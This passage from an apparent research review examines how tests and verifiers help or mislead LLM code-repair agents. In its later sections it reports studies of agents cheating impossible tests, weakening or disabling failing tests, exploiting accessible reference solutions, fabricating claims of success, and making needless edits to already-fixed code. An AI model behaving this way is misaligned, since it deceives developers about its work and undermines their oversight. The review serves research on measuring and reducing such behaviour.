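In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed this limit on HumanEval and a similar set of exercises. They sampled many answers per task, accepted those that passed the original tests, and judged the accepted answers with extended test suites. Several weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples.

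Stroebl and colleagues then assigned a penalty to each false pass, since a hidden bug can do more harm than a correct solution does good. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct answer, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. When the penalty was high enough, the best number was zero. Later tries are riskier because the models solve the easy tasks early, leaving the hard ones, where a passing answer is more likely to be wrong. The right penalty depends on the project, and they don't estimate it for any real one.

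The verifier in these experiments had no false failures. When a checker sometimes accepts wrong patches, each right patch it rejects gives a wrong one another chance to pass. If the weaker agent's tests passed only 70 per cent of right patches, that agent's limit would fall from 54 to 47 per cent. Stroebl and colleagues consider false failures less serious than false passes because the model can always try again, which is right for a checker that never accepts wrong work. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) draws a similar contrast after finding 24 false-failure defects and only two false-pass defects in its own grading programs.

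False failures do even more harm when the agent gets only one attempt. Iyengar tested this with a language model that judged an agent's patches on SWE-bench Verified. Submitting every first attempt resolved 32.5 per cent of tasks, but submitting only those the judge approved resolved 25.1 per cent. This scoring counts an unsubmitted patch as a failure. That suits a benchmark, but a team that would rather have no patch than a bad one might still prefer the filter. When there were more attempts to choose from, filtering began to help, and the best threshold became stricter.

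Later work has mostly refined the limit. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) argues that finer scoring, separate criteria and repeated evaluation can improve the verifier, which would raise the limit. Iyengar's results suggest that repeated evaluation works only if the judges make different mistakes. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised the success rate on difficult science questions by up to 4.8 percentage points. But it made almost no difference on mathematics problems, because a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

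## When does running tests help an agent, and when does it mislead it?

A code-repair agent usually decides whether to run anything, which existing tests to run and whether to write new ones, although the simple model of repeated repair treats the tests as fixed. Three groups of researchers varied these choices in 2026. When the agent did more testing, the number of tasks it resolved changed little. Tests from a separate agent helped or hurt depending on their quality.

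### Taking execution away

In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) counted test runs in 7,745 public records of agents working on SWE-bench tasks. The average was 8.8 runs per task, with averages for particular agents and models ranging from 2 to 19. To measure how much running tests helped, they had three agents attempt the same 200 tasks under five different rules, for a total of 3,000 attempts. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and OpenCode, an open-source agent, with the much weaker Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The tasks were the first 100 in SWE-bench Lite and the first 100 in SWE-bench Verified.

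Under the strictest rule, the prompt told the agent not to run tests or project scripts, and the researchers did not install the project's required libraries. Under the loosest rule, the agent could run anything. The other rules limited it to one test run, limited it to three, or reminded it that every run uses resources. The table shows tasks resolved out of 100, and how many fewer tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) the agent used under the ban than with unrestricted execution.

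| Agent | Benchmark | Execution banned | Budget of one run | Unrestricted | Tokens saved by the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Lite | 63 | 61 | 64 | 56% |
| Claude Code | Verified | 64 | 64 | 67 | 62% |
| Codex | Lite | 74 | 68 | 73 | 14% |
| Codex | Verified | 73 | 72 | 75 | 1% |
| OpenCode | Lite | 7 | 14 | 6 | 26% |
| OpenCode | Verified | 13 | 17 | 14 | 68% |

The two commercial agents scored an average of 1.25 percentage points higher with unrestricted execution than with execution banned, but none of the six differences between these conditions was statistically significant. The ban cut Claude Code's running time by about half. It saved Codex little, because Codex used several hundred thousand tokens per task whether or not it could run tests.

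With 100 tasks in each row, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that execution has no effect. Lin and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which ruled out a gap of five points or more only for Codex on Verified. Across the four commercial rows, execution turned 21 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. Treating these 400 pairs of attempts as independent gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly −2 to +4 points for the effect of execution, so it could still help solve several more tasks in every hundred.

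Claude Code also did not fully obey the ban on running tests. It tried to run them about 0.8 times per task and got a usable pass or fail about 0.4 times, compared with about five times when unrestricted. When the researchers blocked the test commands, Claude Code resolved 63 of the Verified tasks, four fewer than with unrestricted execution. Budgets restricted testing even less. OpenCode did best with a budget of one run, which Lin and colleagues attribute to test output taking up too much of the model's limited context when it has no budget. But OpenCode ignored the budget and started about 13 test runs per Lite task, more than the 11 it started when unrestricted, so some other effect of the prompt, or chance, must explain the better result.

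Memorisation is harder to rule out. A model that has memorised the human repair gains little from testing its own, and contamination is a known problem on SWE-bench. Lin and colleagues compared the patches that each agent wrote with and without execution, and found them identical on 24 per cent of tasks for Claude Code and 1 per cent for Codex. Word-for-word recall is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation, but a model could have memorised which function to change, and how, and still write the code differently each time.

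They also point out that the Qwen model's training data ends before the release of Verified, and that OpenCode shows no gap either. The training cutoff offers limited protection, because the human repairs were on GitHub well before Verified came out. OpenCode resolved so few tasks that removing execution could not have lowered its score much. The result applies best to well-known open-source projects, and execution should matter at least somewhat more for a team with private code.

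The resolve rate may also understate the benefits of running tests. An agent that runs a project's whole suite could catch damage that SWE-bench's narrower selection of tests misses, but doing so would not raise its resolve rate.

### Failures that had passed the agent's own tests

Lin and colleagues examined the tasks that each agent failed both with and without execution. Among the failures where Claude Code ran tests after editing the code, 81 per cent had at least one passing run. For Codex, the share was 100 per cent. The paper gives two different counts of Claude Code's failures, 58 and 84, so the exact shares are uncertain, but both agents clearly submitted many patches that passed tests the agents had chosen and then failed the official ones.

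The agents' tests may have been useful despite these figures. Suppose an agent makes ten mistakes, its tests catch nine, and it keeps editing until everything passes. Its one failed patch will have passed its own tests, so the share of failed patches that passed is 100 per cent, even though the tests prevented nine other failures. Some of the failed patches may also have been correct, since the official tests for Verified reject some good repairs.

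Comparing runs with and without the ban on execution gives better evidence. If the agents' own tests had caught many mistakes that the agents could fix, the ban would have lowered their scores by more than a point or two. The commercial agents made only one edit in 54 to 66 per cent of attempts, so testing often confirmed a patch that the agent was going to submit anyway.

Execution did not help much with fault localisation either. On tasks that Claude Code resolved both with and without execution, it edited at least one of the right files 98 per cent of the time when execution was banned and 97 per cent when it was allowed. Before its first edits on these tasks, it ran tests 164 times, and only about half of those runs produced anything that pointed to the fault, such as a stack trace. Many of the others stopped on a missing library or printed a general success message.

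OpenCode failed in a different way, mostly by not producing a patch that passed any test. It ran tests after editing in only about half of its failures, and at least one test run passed in 11 per cent of those, so a false pass from its own tests can't have misled it very often.

Execution did not appear to help more on complicated faults when Lin and colleagues grouped the Verified tasks by the number of separate places the reference patch changes. On the 13 tasks with four or more such places, Claude Code resolved six without execution and three with it. Thirteen tasks are too few to show that execution hurts on hard faults.

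### Asking for more test files, or fewer

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied only the new test files that agents write, in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*. They used mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness that gives the model a command line and lets it make most decisions about testing. On the 500 Verified tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files for 83.6 per cent of tasks and resolved 74.4 per cent. GPT-5.2 wrote them for 2.4 per cent and resolved 71.8 per cent. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for almost every task and resolved 63.4 per cent.

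Chen and colleagues changed the prompt for four models to see what the tests contributed, because comparing different models can't separate the effect of tests from the models' other differences. They asked two models that could have tested more to write at least one new test file, and told two that tested heavily to write none.

| Model | New instruction | Tasks that switched as asked | Tasks resolved, before and after | Change in input tokens |
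|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a test file | 93.2% | 359, 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a test file | 36.8% | 371, 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no test files | 68.0% | 317, 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no test files | 74.6% | 300, 291 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in tasks resolved was statistically significant. However, the intervals include losses that would matter. For Kimi, the interval runs from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 1.2. Chen and colleagues therefore do not call the conditions equally effective. They also do not attribute the differences solely to the prompts, because each model attempted each task once per prompt, and some of the original runs used a different version of the harness or a different route to the model.

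Both models that stopped writing tests did slightly worse. Together they solved 22 fewer tasks out of 1,000, with a rough 95 per cent interval from −5 points to just above zero. New test files probably helped these models a little, though perhaps not enough to justify half of Kimi's input tokens. The instruction still let the agents run the project's existing tests and short command-line checks, so the experiment measures the value of new test files rather than of testing in general.

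With the new prompt, GPT-5.2 resolved 27 tasks that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had resolved, so its total didn't change. The extra tests may have fixed some patches and broken others. But an agent's results also vary from one run to the next, so without a second run of the original prompt, there's no way to tell how many of those 54 changes the tests caused.

The contents of the files may help explain the small effect. On the tasks it resolved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 print statements and five assertions. All five models in this part of the study wrote more print statements than assertions. An unexpected printed value can lead the agent to recheck the code, but a print statement doesn't specify what the value should be. The agent has to judge whether the value looks right, using the same understanding of the bug report that it used to write the patch.

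### How a mistake gets from the code into the test

An agent can make the same mistake in a patch and in the test it writes for that patch. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that fails only on an empty list. An agent that overlooks this condition may change how the function handles non-empty lists, then test it with a non-empty list. The test passes and the agent stops, but the original fault is still there. If the same agent is asked for more tests, those may also use only non-empty lists.

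In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how strongly faulty code affects the tests written after it. They had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write ten solutions to each of a large set of short programming exercises. After discarding correct programs and those with obvious faults, they kept the program for each exercise that failed the fewest reference tests.

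They then asked for tests in two ways. In one, the request came in the same conversation as the faulty program, as in an ordinary coding session. In the other, the model had only the task description, in a new conversation. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution. Tests written after the code detected about 14 per cent of the faults, compared with about 25 per cent for tests written from the description alone. The gap ranged from 8 to 18 percentage points across the five models.

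A model that can see the code seems to rely on it more than on the description. In new conversations that included the faulty code, adding the task description raised fault detection by an average of only 1.9 points. Asking the model to reason step by step or to question its own tests didn't close the gap. With the self-questioning prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote nearly twice as many tests as it did from the description alone, but they detected fewer faults.

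The better tests probably differed in their expected answers. A model that has read the faulty `split_bill` might test it on 1,000 cents and three people, which triggers the fault, and then assert that each person should pay 333. The better tests did not run more of the code, since nearly all the test suites executed over 90 per cent of the lines. In many cases, tests written from the description triggered the faulty behaviour less often than the others did.

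Every program in the study was wrong, so the study can't show how often tests written from a description reject correct code. It also used short exercises, and a real bug report may be vaguer than an exercise. Even the better method missed three quarters of the faults, though Konstantinou and colleagues had chosen faults that were hard to detect.

*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that when models wrote tests for buggy code, 3.84 per cent of the tests passed on the buggy code and failed on the corrected version, while 2.98 per cent did the opposite and caught the bug. The remaining tests did not distinguish the two versions.

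Tests of this kind can cause trouble long after the agent has finished. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) describes an experiment with 60,780 artificial faults in 145 pull requests. For between 8.4 and 16.9 per cent of the faults, depending on the set-up, the generated test suite contained a test that passed on the faulty code and failed on the intended code. Several commits later, 83 to 91 per cent of these tests still passed only on the faulty code. When somebody repairs the fault, such a test will fail even though the repair is correct, and may lead the next agent to put the fault back.

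### Giving the tests to a separate agent

ExecCritic, the system that Tao and colleagues built, tries to prevent shared mistakes by having one agent write the test and another write the patch. It works as follows:

1. The test agent receives the bug report and the original code, but no candidate patch. It writes a test, the exact command that runs it, and a short statement of the behaviour it checks.
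2. The harness runs the test on the original, faulty code. The test must run properly and fail. The test agent has up to five attempts to produce one that does.
3. The harness freezes the test and runs it on the repair agent's first patch. The repair agent receives the output, but can't read or change the test.
4. If the patch passes, the work ends. If it fails, the repair agent can revise the patch up to five times, or submit it anyway if it thinks the test is wrong.

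If the test agent never produces a qualifying test, the first patch stands.

The rule that a test must first fail on the faulty code would exclude the ordinary-list test, because the original function already handles ordinary lists. It would also exclude any test whose required output matches what the faulty code produces. But a test can satisfy the rule by failing for the wrong reason. A test that requires the spare cent to go to the last person would qualify, because the original `split_bill` doesn't hand out the spare cent at all, but a good patch that gives the cent to the first person would then fail that test.

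To measure how often this kind of error occurs, Tao and colleagues also ran each test on the code with the reference patch applied, without showing either agent the result. They counted a test as valid if it failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code. The open model Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B produced a valid test for 22.2 per cent of the Verified tasks, and GPT-5.6 for 87.8 per cent. Further training on writing tests raised the Qwen model's rate to 62.2 per cent.

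The Qwen model was also the repair agent, both in its original form and after separate training on repair. The table shows the share of Verified tasks it resolved with tests from different sources, including the official fail-to-pass tests for comparison.

| Source of the tests | Valid tests | Original repair agent | Trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No separate test | | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Original Qwen | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
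| Trained Qwen | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Official fail-to-pass tests | | 69.4% | 77.6% |

The weak tests lowered the original repair agent's resolve rate by 3.9 points, while GPT-5.6's tests raised it by 4.1 and the official tests raised it by 8.2. The three sets of tests ranked in the same order for the trained agent. The repeated-repair model predicts that tests will lower the resolve rate, as the weak tests did, when false failures are common.

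By the table's figures, improving the tests helped about as much as improving the repair agent. Replacing the original Qwen tests with the trained ones added 6.8 points for the original agent and 8.0 for the trained one. Training the agent added 7.3 points with the original tests and 8.5 with the trained ones.

That comparison overstates the benefit of the trained Qwen tests, because about half of their gain comes from undoing the harm that the weak tests caused. Compared with having no separate tests, the trained tests added only 2.9 points for the original agent and 4.3 for the trained one. Training the repair agent added 7.1 points without any separate tests. For this system, a team with no separate tests would gain more from the trained agent than from the trained tests, although using both gives the best result, 72.6 per cent.

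The paper doesn't quantify the uncertainty in these differences. Tao and colleagues averaged three repair runs but generated the tests only once per task, so a second set of tests could give somewhat different results. A four-point difference is 20 of the 500 tasks. The full system also uses more computation than the original agent, and using that extra computation in another way might produce some of the 11.4-point total gain.

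GPT-5.6 also gained from separate tests, but much less on SWE-Bench Pro, the harder benchmark. On Verified, tests it generated raised its resolve rate from 81.5 to 85.7 per cent, about half the gain from the official tests, which raised it to 89.7 per cent. On SWE-Bench Pro, its generated tests raised the rate only from 61.6 to 62.3 per cent, while the official tests raised it to 73.4 per cent.

Tao and colleagues suggest that the generated tests cover too little of a Pro task. Each one focuses on a single behaviour, whereas the median Pro task has three fail-to-pass tests and the average is 14. Pro's over-strict official tests may be another reason. An agent that sees their output can learn required details that are missing from the task description, and a test based on that description could not provide them. Results with the official tests may therefore overstate how much a fair, accurate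 test would help, especially on Pro.

Two of the repairs show how an outside test can help. In one Django task, the code had to reject an argument of the wrong type. The first patch checked the type only if the argument was non-empty, so it accepted an empty list, much as in the invented example. The outside test used an empty list and failed, which led the repair agent to correct the condition.

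The other task involved Sphinx, which garbled the type `dict(str, str)` in documentation because it split the text at the comma. The repair agent first edited the wrong parser. The test output showed that the text was still garbled, and after two rounds the agent found the right file. Here running a test did help the agent locate the bug, though the final patch still contained the unnecessary edit to the first parser.

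### Independence and accuracy

These experiments mostly support the view that an agent's own checks add little because they repeat what the agent already believes, while independent and accurate checks add more. However, this repetition only partly explains why the agent's own checks add little, and accuracy matters more than independence.

An agent can understand a task correctly and still write poor tests. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026), models built small services from a specification, and the programs were correct. The researchers then planted 46 faults in the programs to see which tests would catch them. Tests from a verifier that started in a fresh context caught significantly more of the faults than the builder's own tests did. The builder's tests missed faults because they left out some subtle interactions between features, not because they repeated a misreading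 of the specification.

In Sion and April's study, using a verifier from a different provider did not increase the number of faults caught. This fits Konstantinou and colleagues' finding that a model wrote better tests for its own code when it could no longer see that code. A fresh context may provide much of the useful independence, although Sion and April studied only three services. They also cite an older experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately developed versions of a program failed in correlated ways. Similarly, two agents that never communicate can misread an ambiguous bug report in the same way.

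An inaccurate test can mislead a repair agent even if a separate agent wrote it without seeing the patch. In ExecCritic, both the weak and the strong tests were written this way, but the repair agent did worse with the weak ones than with no separate test. Freezing the test keeps the repair agent from weakening a good test or correcting a bad one.

Writing an accurate check is difficult even for strong models. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write programs that judge whether a solution to a task is correct. These programs rejected between 79 and 96 per cent of invalid solutions, depending on the model, but accepted only 21 to 70 per cent of valid ones. On the code tasks, which came from SWE-bench Verified, they accepted 40 per cent of valid patches on average. Some programs required the patch to contain particular text or make the repair in a particular place,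 and rejected working code before running it.

Most of the false failures Yin and colleagues analysed came from checkers that rejected every solution. Such a checker easily meets ExecCritic's requirement to fail on the faulty code. The models could try out their checkers before submitting them, but in the cases Yin and colleagues examined, the models either used sample solutions that shared the checker's wrong assumptions or never confirmed that any correct solution passed.

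No experiment has completely separated the effect of a test's independence from the effect of its accuracy. That would require comparing equally accurate tests from the repair agent and a separate agent. On current evidence, a fresh context helps mainly by making the tests more accurate, and a weak model's tests may not be accurate enough to be worth following.

An agent's own checks help most when they produce evidence it couldn't have predicted from its reading of the task. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes agents that wrote their own version of `make`, a tool for building software. All the agents' tests passed, but at first their version could build little more than a simple C program. Trying it on real software exposed missing features that took about another week to add. Nobody had to work out the expected answer in advance, because they only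 had to see whether the software built.

A team's existing tests may also give an agent new information, since people usually wrote them before the fault was found and without seeing the agent's patch. None of the three main experiments measured their value separately. Lin and colleagues banned all execution, including these tests, Chen and colleagues left them available throughout, and Tao and colleagues studied only the effect of adding a new test. Existing tests are probably most useful for catching damage to other features. They usually can't confirm the repair itself, because a test that correctly covered the faulty behaviour would already have been failing.

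## What unhelpful changes do agents make?

An agent that acts on a wrong signal can break a program or make it harder to maintain. The table groups unhelpful changes by the error that usually causes them, with examples from the online shop.

| Unhelpful change | Usual signal error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Editing code that was already right | A stale report or a false failure | A colleague has already fixed `split_bill`, but the agent rewrites it because the report is still open |
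| Repairing the wrong cause | A failure that points to the wrong place | The exchange-rate service times out during a checkout test, and the agent rewrites the code that adds up the basket |
| Hiding a failure | A failing test that the agent can't explain or satisfy | The agent changes "the shares add up to the total" to "the shares come within a cent of the total" |
| Special-casing | A test with too few cases | `split_bill` returns the right shares for 1,000 cents and three people, but still loses cents on other amounts |
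| Rewriting too much | Tests that pass large and small patches alike | The agent replaces the whole billing module to correct one line |

The match is loose. An agent can also misread an accurate signal, or rewrite a module when no test gave it a reason to.

### Editing code that was already right

A bug report can stay open long after someone has fixed the bug. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do with such reports. Its benchmark, FixedBench, consists of 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with the reference patch already applied. The agent receives the original report and fails if it changes any executable code, though it may add tests, comments and documentation.

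The study tested five models, each in its maker's own harness: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and the open model Qwen3.5-122B. The agents made needless edits in 35 to 65 per cent of cases. Conditions were favourable, since the project's tests ran without set-up and the latest commit was the repair itself.

Gloaguen and colleagues then varied the prompt for two of the models. The table shows how often each model correctly left the code alone, with a margin of error of at most about seven points.

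| Prompt | What it adds to the report | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | Nothing | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit | Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce | Reproduce the fault, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Abstain or fix | Reproduce the fault, and if it is absent, say so and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Telling the agent to reproduce the fault made no difference to Sonnet and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. Only the prompt that allowed the agent to leave the code unchanged helped. It didn't make the agents fix fewer faults on ordinary tasks, where the fault was still present. Sonnet's resolve rate on those tasks rose from 72.0 to 72.5 per cent, and GPT-5.4 mini's rose from 60.8 to 65.5 per cent.

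Sonnet's recorded steps help explain this. With the plain report, it checked the version history in 64 per cent of the runs where it rightly changed nothing, and in 31 per cent of those where it made needless edits. But in about a quarter of the runs with needless edits, it had recognised that the fault was gone and edited the code anyway. It recognised that the fault was already fixed in 79.5 per cent of runs with the reproduce prompt and 81.0 per cent with the abstain-or-fix prompt, yet its abstention rate was 15 percentage points higher with the second prompt. A language model labelled the recorded steps, and human reviewers agreed with about 80 per cent of the labels they checked.

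Gloaguen and colleagues call this an action bias and suspect that it comes from training on tasks that nearly always require a change. Extra reasoning did not significantly reduce it. GPT-5.4 mini's rate of correct abstention rose from 61.5 to 65.8 per cent as they increased its reasoning effort through four settings. But the rate was 60.5 per cent in the main experiment, which also used the highest setting, so two runs at the same setting differed by more than the apparent gain.

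When the repository already contained a correct, passing test for the reported fault, abstention rose from 65.0 to 72.7 per cent for Sonnet and from 60.5 to 70.0 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini. Both models improved more with the abstain-or-fix prompt, which gave them permission to stop. Removing the version history and the working environment lowered abstention to 50.0 per cent for Sonnet and 52.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini, but the abstain-or-fix prompt still raised it to 72.9 and 85.0 per cent, respectively.

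An earlier write-up by ETH SRI, the Zurich research group behind FixedBench, used 235 tasks, more than half of them from newer and less familiar projects. It included larger models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and none abstained on significantly more than half of the tasks. In one run, GPT-5.4 mini edited Django's database client before running any checks. In another, GLM-5 found that an earlier change had fixed the reported fault, then edited unrelated code to fix a bug that didn't exist. No FixedBench results for newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra, appear to be public.

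FixedBench counts edits without measuring the harm they do, so a redundant check counts the same as a new bug. It also doesn't measure how many stale reports a team will receive. Gloaguen and colleagues cite a finding that up to 49 per cent of bug reports are duplicates, but a duplicate of an unsolved report still describes a real fault. On a related measure, *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports that only 5.9 per cent of 306 rejected agent fixes had been superseded, typically because another pull request dealt with the same issue.

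### Leaving a fault in half-repaired code

The abstain-or-fix prompt, which best prevented needless edits, also made agents more likely to change nothing when an edit was needed. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this on 150 tasks for which a weak model, GPT-5 nano, had written a patch that failed the tests. They applied the bad patch and gave the agents the original report. With the report alone, Sonnet 4.6 changed nothing on 70.7 per cent of these tasks and GPT-5.4 mini on 77.3 per cent. With the abstain-or-fix prompt, those figures rose to 81.3 and 93.6 per cent.

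A half-finished repair may well pass the most obvious check. For example, an agent that tests the shop's incomplete comma repair by entering 1,000 will see it work and conclude that the repair is finished.

The bad patches lowered resolution rates more than the abstain-or-fix prompt did. On the same tasks, Sonnet resolved 27.3 per cent when it started from the original code and 8.7 per cent when it started from the half-repaired code. GPT-5.4 mini resolved 24.4 and 5.3 per cent. Adding the prompt to the half-repaired condition lowered the rates further, to 6.0 per cent for Sonnet and 2.9 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini. This drop could be chance, so most of the edits the prompt prevented would probably have failed anyway. Still, an agent that wrongly reports a fault as gone may lead the team to close the report, which can be worse than a failed attempt. The prompt looks better suited to a backlog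 of old reports than to code that other agents have already tried to repair. Google has tested separate policies for when its agents should abstain.

### Repairing the wrong cause

An agent that knows the code is broken may still repair something else. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 recorded runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks that covers much more than bug repair. The runs used seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in three harnesses. In each of the 1,184 failed runs, reviewers marked the decisive error and the point after which the agent never recovered. They then classified what the agent mostly did with its remaining steps, which the study counts as wasted.

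| What the agent mostly did | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |
| Gave up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |

The agents that repaired the wrong problem had noticed that something was wrong but misdiagnosed it. Each repair was plausible by itself, but further attempts did not correct the diagnosis. A long series of repairs is therefore a reason to doubt the diagnosis, since successful runs recovered from their errors in a median of five steps, while failed attempts at recovery took 12.

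Some of the mistaken beliefs began with a misleading signal. In one run, a command to enter a project's folder failed without printing anything. The agent assumed it had worked and built a website in the wrong place. The first error message appeared 21 steps later. In another, the system returned an error because it could not find `sudo`, a program for running commands with administrator rights. The agent concluded that it lacked permission to create a folder, when only the program was missing.

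Better signals would have prevented only some of these failures. Zhao and colleagues attribute 58 per cent of the decisive errors to ignoring, forgetting or misreading available information, or to failing to check an assumption. Obstacles in the environment account for 9 per cent. Visible signs of error appeared in 74 per cent of successful runs and 72 per cent of failed ones. Where signs appeared, agents responded to at least one in 92 per cent of the successful runs but 37 per cent of the failed ones. Timing may explain part of that gap, since half of the failed runs had become unrecoverable by about step 12, which left the agent less time to respond. The results come from 2025 models, and reviewers could identify when a run became unrecoverable only in hindsight.

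A wrong diagnosis is especially hard to spot when a test fails at random, because the failure may go away by itself. *Lessons Learned from Fixing Flaky Tests with Claude*, by the programmer Henrik Warne (August 2026), describes an example. Warne's team had cut the running time of 1,360 tests from 40 minutes to four by running many in parallel, but the tests now interfered with each other, and in most runs a few failed. Claude proposed fixes, and Warne committed them without fully understanding them. The failures became rarer but did not stop. A colleague then questioned many of the changes in review, and several plausible-sounding ones turned out to have no effect.

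Warne started again and questioned Claude about each fix, and Claude sometimes withdrew its explanation. Many of its other diagnoses were right, and fewer than one run in ten now has a flaky failure. Useless fixes are easy to accept because a test that fails in one run out of ten will pass ten runs in a row about 35 per cent of the time, even if the fix does nothing. We can't tell from one team's experience how often agents propose such fixes.

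### Hiding a failure

Adding a wait to a flaky test can fix the test or hide a fault in the code. Suppose the shop's checkout test sometimes fails because the total has not yet appeared on the page. A longer wait is the right fix if the test checks for the total too early, but it hides a problem that customers will notice if the shop's code has become slow. Adding a retry can do more damage, because a retry around the code that charges a card may charge some customers twice.

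Google's FlowAgent has produced clearer cases. Ziftci and colleagues show one suggested fix that disabled the failing test and left a note to investigate later, and another that suppressed the error from a failed assertion. A third changed an assertion that exactly 3 messages were sent so that it accepted any number above 2, which means the test would pass even if the program sent 30. FlowAgent also sometimes proposed undoing the developer's change, which removes the failure but also discards the developer's work. Several developers found such suggestions frustrating.

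In a trial before the launch, three experienced developers judged FlowAgent's fix correct for 131 of 195 test failures. The other 64 were wrong or inexact in various ways, so hidden failures account for at most a third of the 195.

FlowAgent's instructions may encourage some of this, because they mention updating a test's expected values as one possible fix. Updating them is often right, since an old test may check for behaviour the developer meant to replace. Reviewers therefore need to know what the change was for to tell whether an edited test hides a failure.

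Agents don't seem to delete tests unusually often in the pull requests that teams merge. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 18,375 merged pull requests that involved agents with 95,759 that showed no sign of them, from the same 391 Java projects. For changes of similar size, the odds that a pull request deleted tests were 23 to 49 per cent lower when an agent had taken part. Pull requests that modified tests were also more likely to add assertions if an agent was involved. This is only partly reassuring, because reviewers may have rejected the worst changes or corrected them before merging.

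### Satisfying a test without solving the problem

Frozen tests, like those in ExecCritic, stop an agent from weakening assertions but not from special-casing, which means writing code that treats the tested inputs differently from all others. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents special-case, alter tests or get round them in other ways. They changed the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the written task. They then told agents to follow the task and leave the tests alone, so an agent could pass only by breaking these instructions.

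One version of the benchmark changes a single expected value. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks altered this way. The other version adds a test that contradicts an existing one, so a model can pass both only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 54 per cent of these SWE-bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 50 per cent and o3 49 per cent. The rates were much lower on short programming exercises, where GPT-5 passed 2.9 per cent of the tasks with one changed value.

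These figures suggest what may happen when a team's own test is wrong and the agent can't finish without passing it. They don't show how often agents cheat on ordinary repairs, because they come from 2025 models on tasks that are impossible by design. Across all the models, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate on the contradictory tests from 33 to 38 per cent.

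Giving agents another way to finish reduced cheating far more. When Zhong and colleagues let an agent stop and flag the task for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory tests fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. The abstain-or-fix prompt in FixedBench similarly reduced needless edits. Zhao and colleagues found fabricated claims of success in 26 per cent of their failed runs, and 84 per cent of these fabrications began at or after the point of no return. Agents therefore appear most likely to fake a result when they can't reach a real one and have no accepted way to say so.

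A patch alone often can't show whether an agent was misled by a check or knowingly wrote code just to pass it. For example, the over-strict test requires the spare cent to go to the last person. A misled agent believes the team wants this and writes code to match, so correcting the test also corrects the agent. Another agent may see that the test conflicts with the report and write whatever will pass. Correcting this one test may not help much with that agent, because it may exploit the next weak test.

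Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, tried to make this distinction in 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. They call a pass a violation only if the record contains evidence that there was a concrete way around the evaluation, that the agent knowingly chose to use it, and that doing so affected the grade or was intended to. If a run passed without properly solving the task but lacks that evidence, they call the pass unearned and treat the check as too weak. The distinction is hard to apply even with the full record. When two of the researchers independently sorted 39 runs into legitimate passes, unearned passes and violations, they agreed on 31.

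The violation rate varied between models. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, it rose from 24 per cent of the compared tasks for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73 per cent for Fable 5, then fell to 11 per cent for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 2 per cent for GPT-5.1 to 68 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra. Many of the violations involved finding a reference solution that the benchmark had left accessible, so these figures are not rates of special-casing. The set-ups also differed between models. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was only 13 per cent, which suggests that a benchmark's opportunities for violations matter as much as the model.

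The two most recent models show that high violation rates are not inevitable in capable agents. Luo and colleagues checked whether Fable 5.1 had a lower rate than Fable 5 only because it passed fewer of the tasks that invite violations. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 had a violation rate of 67 per cent, so most of the improvement was real.

### Rewriting more than the fault requires

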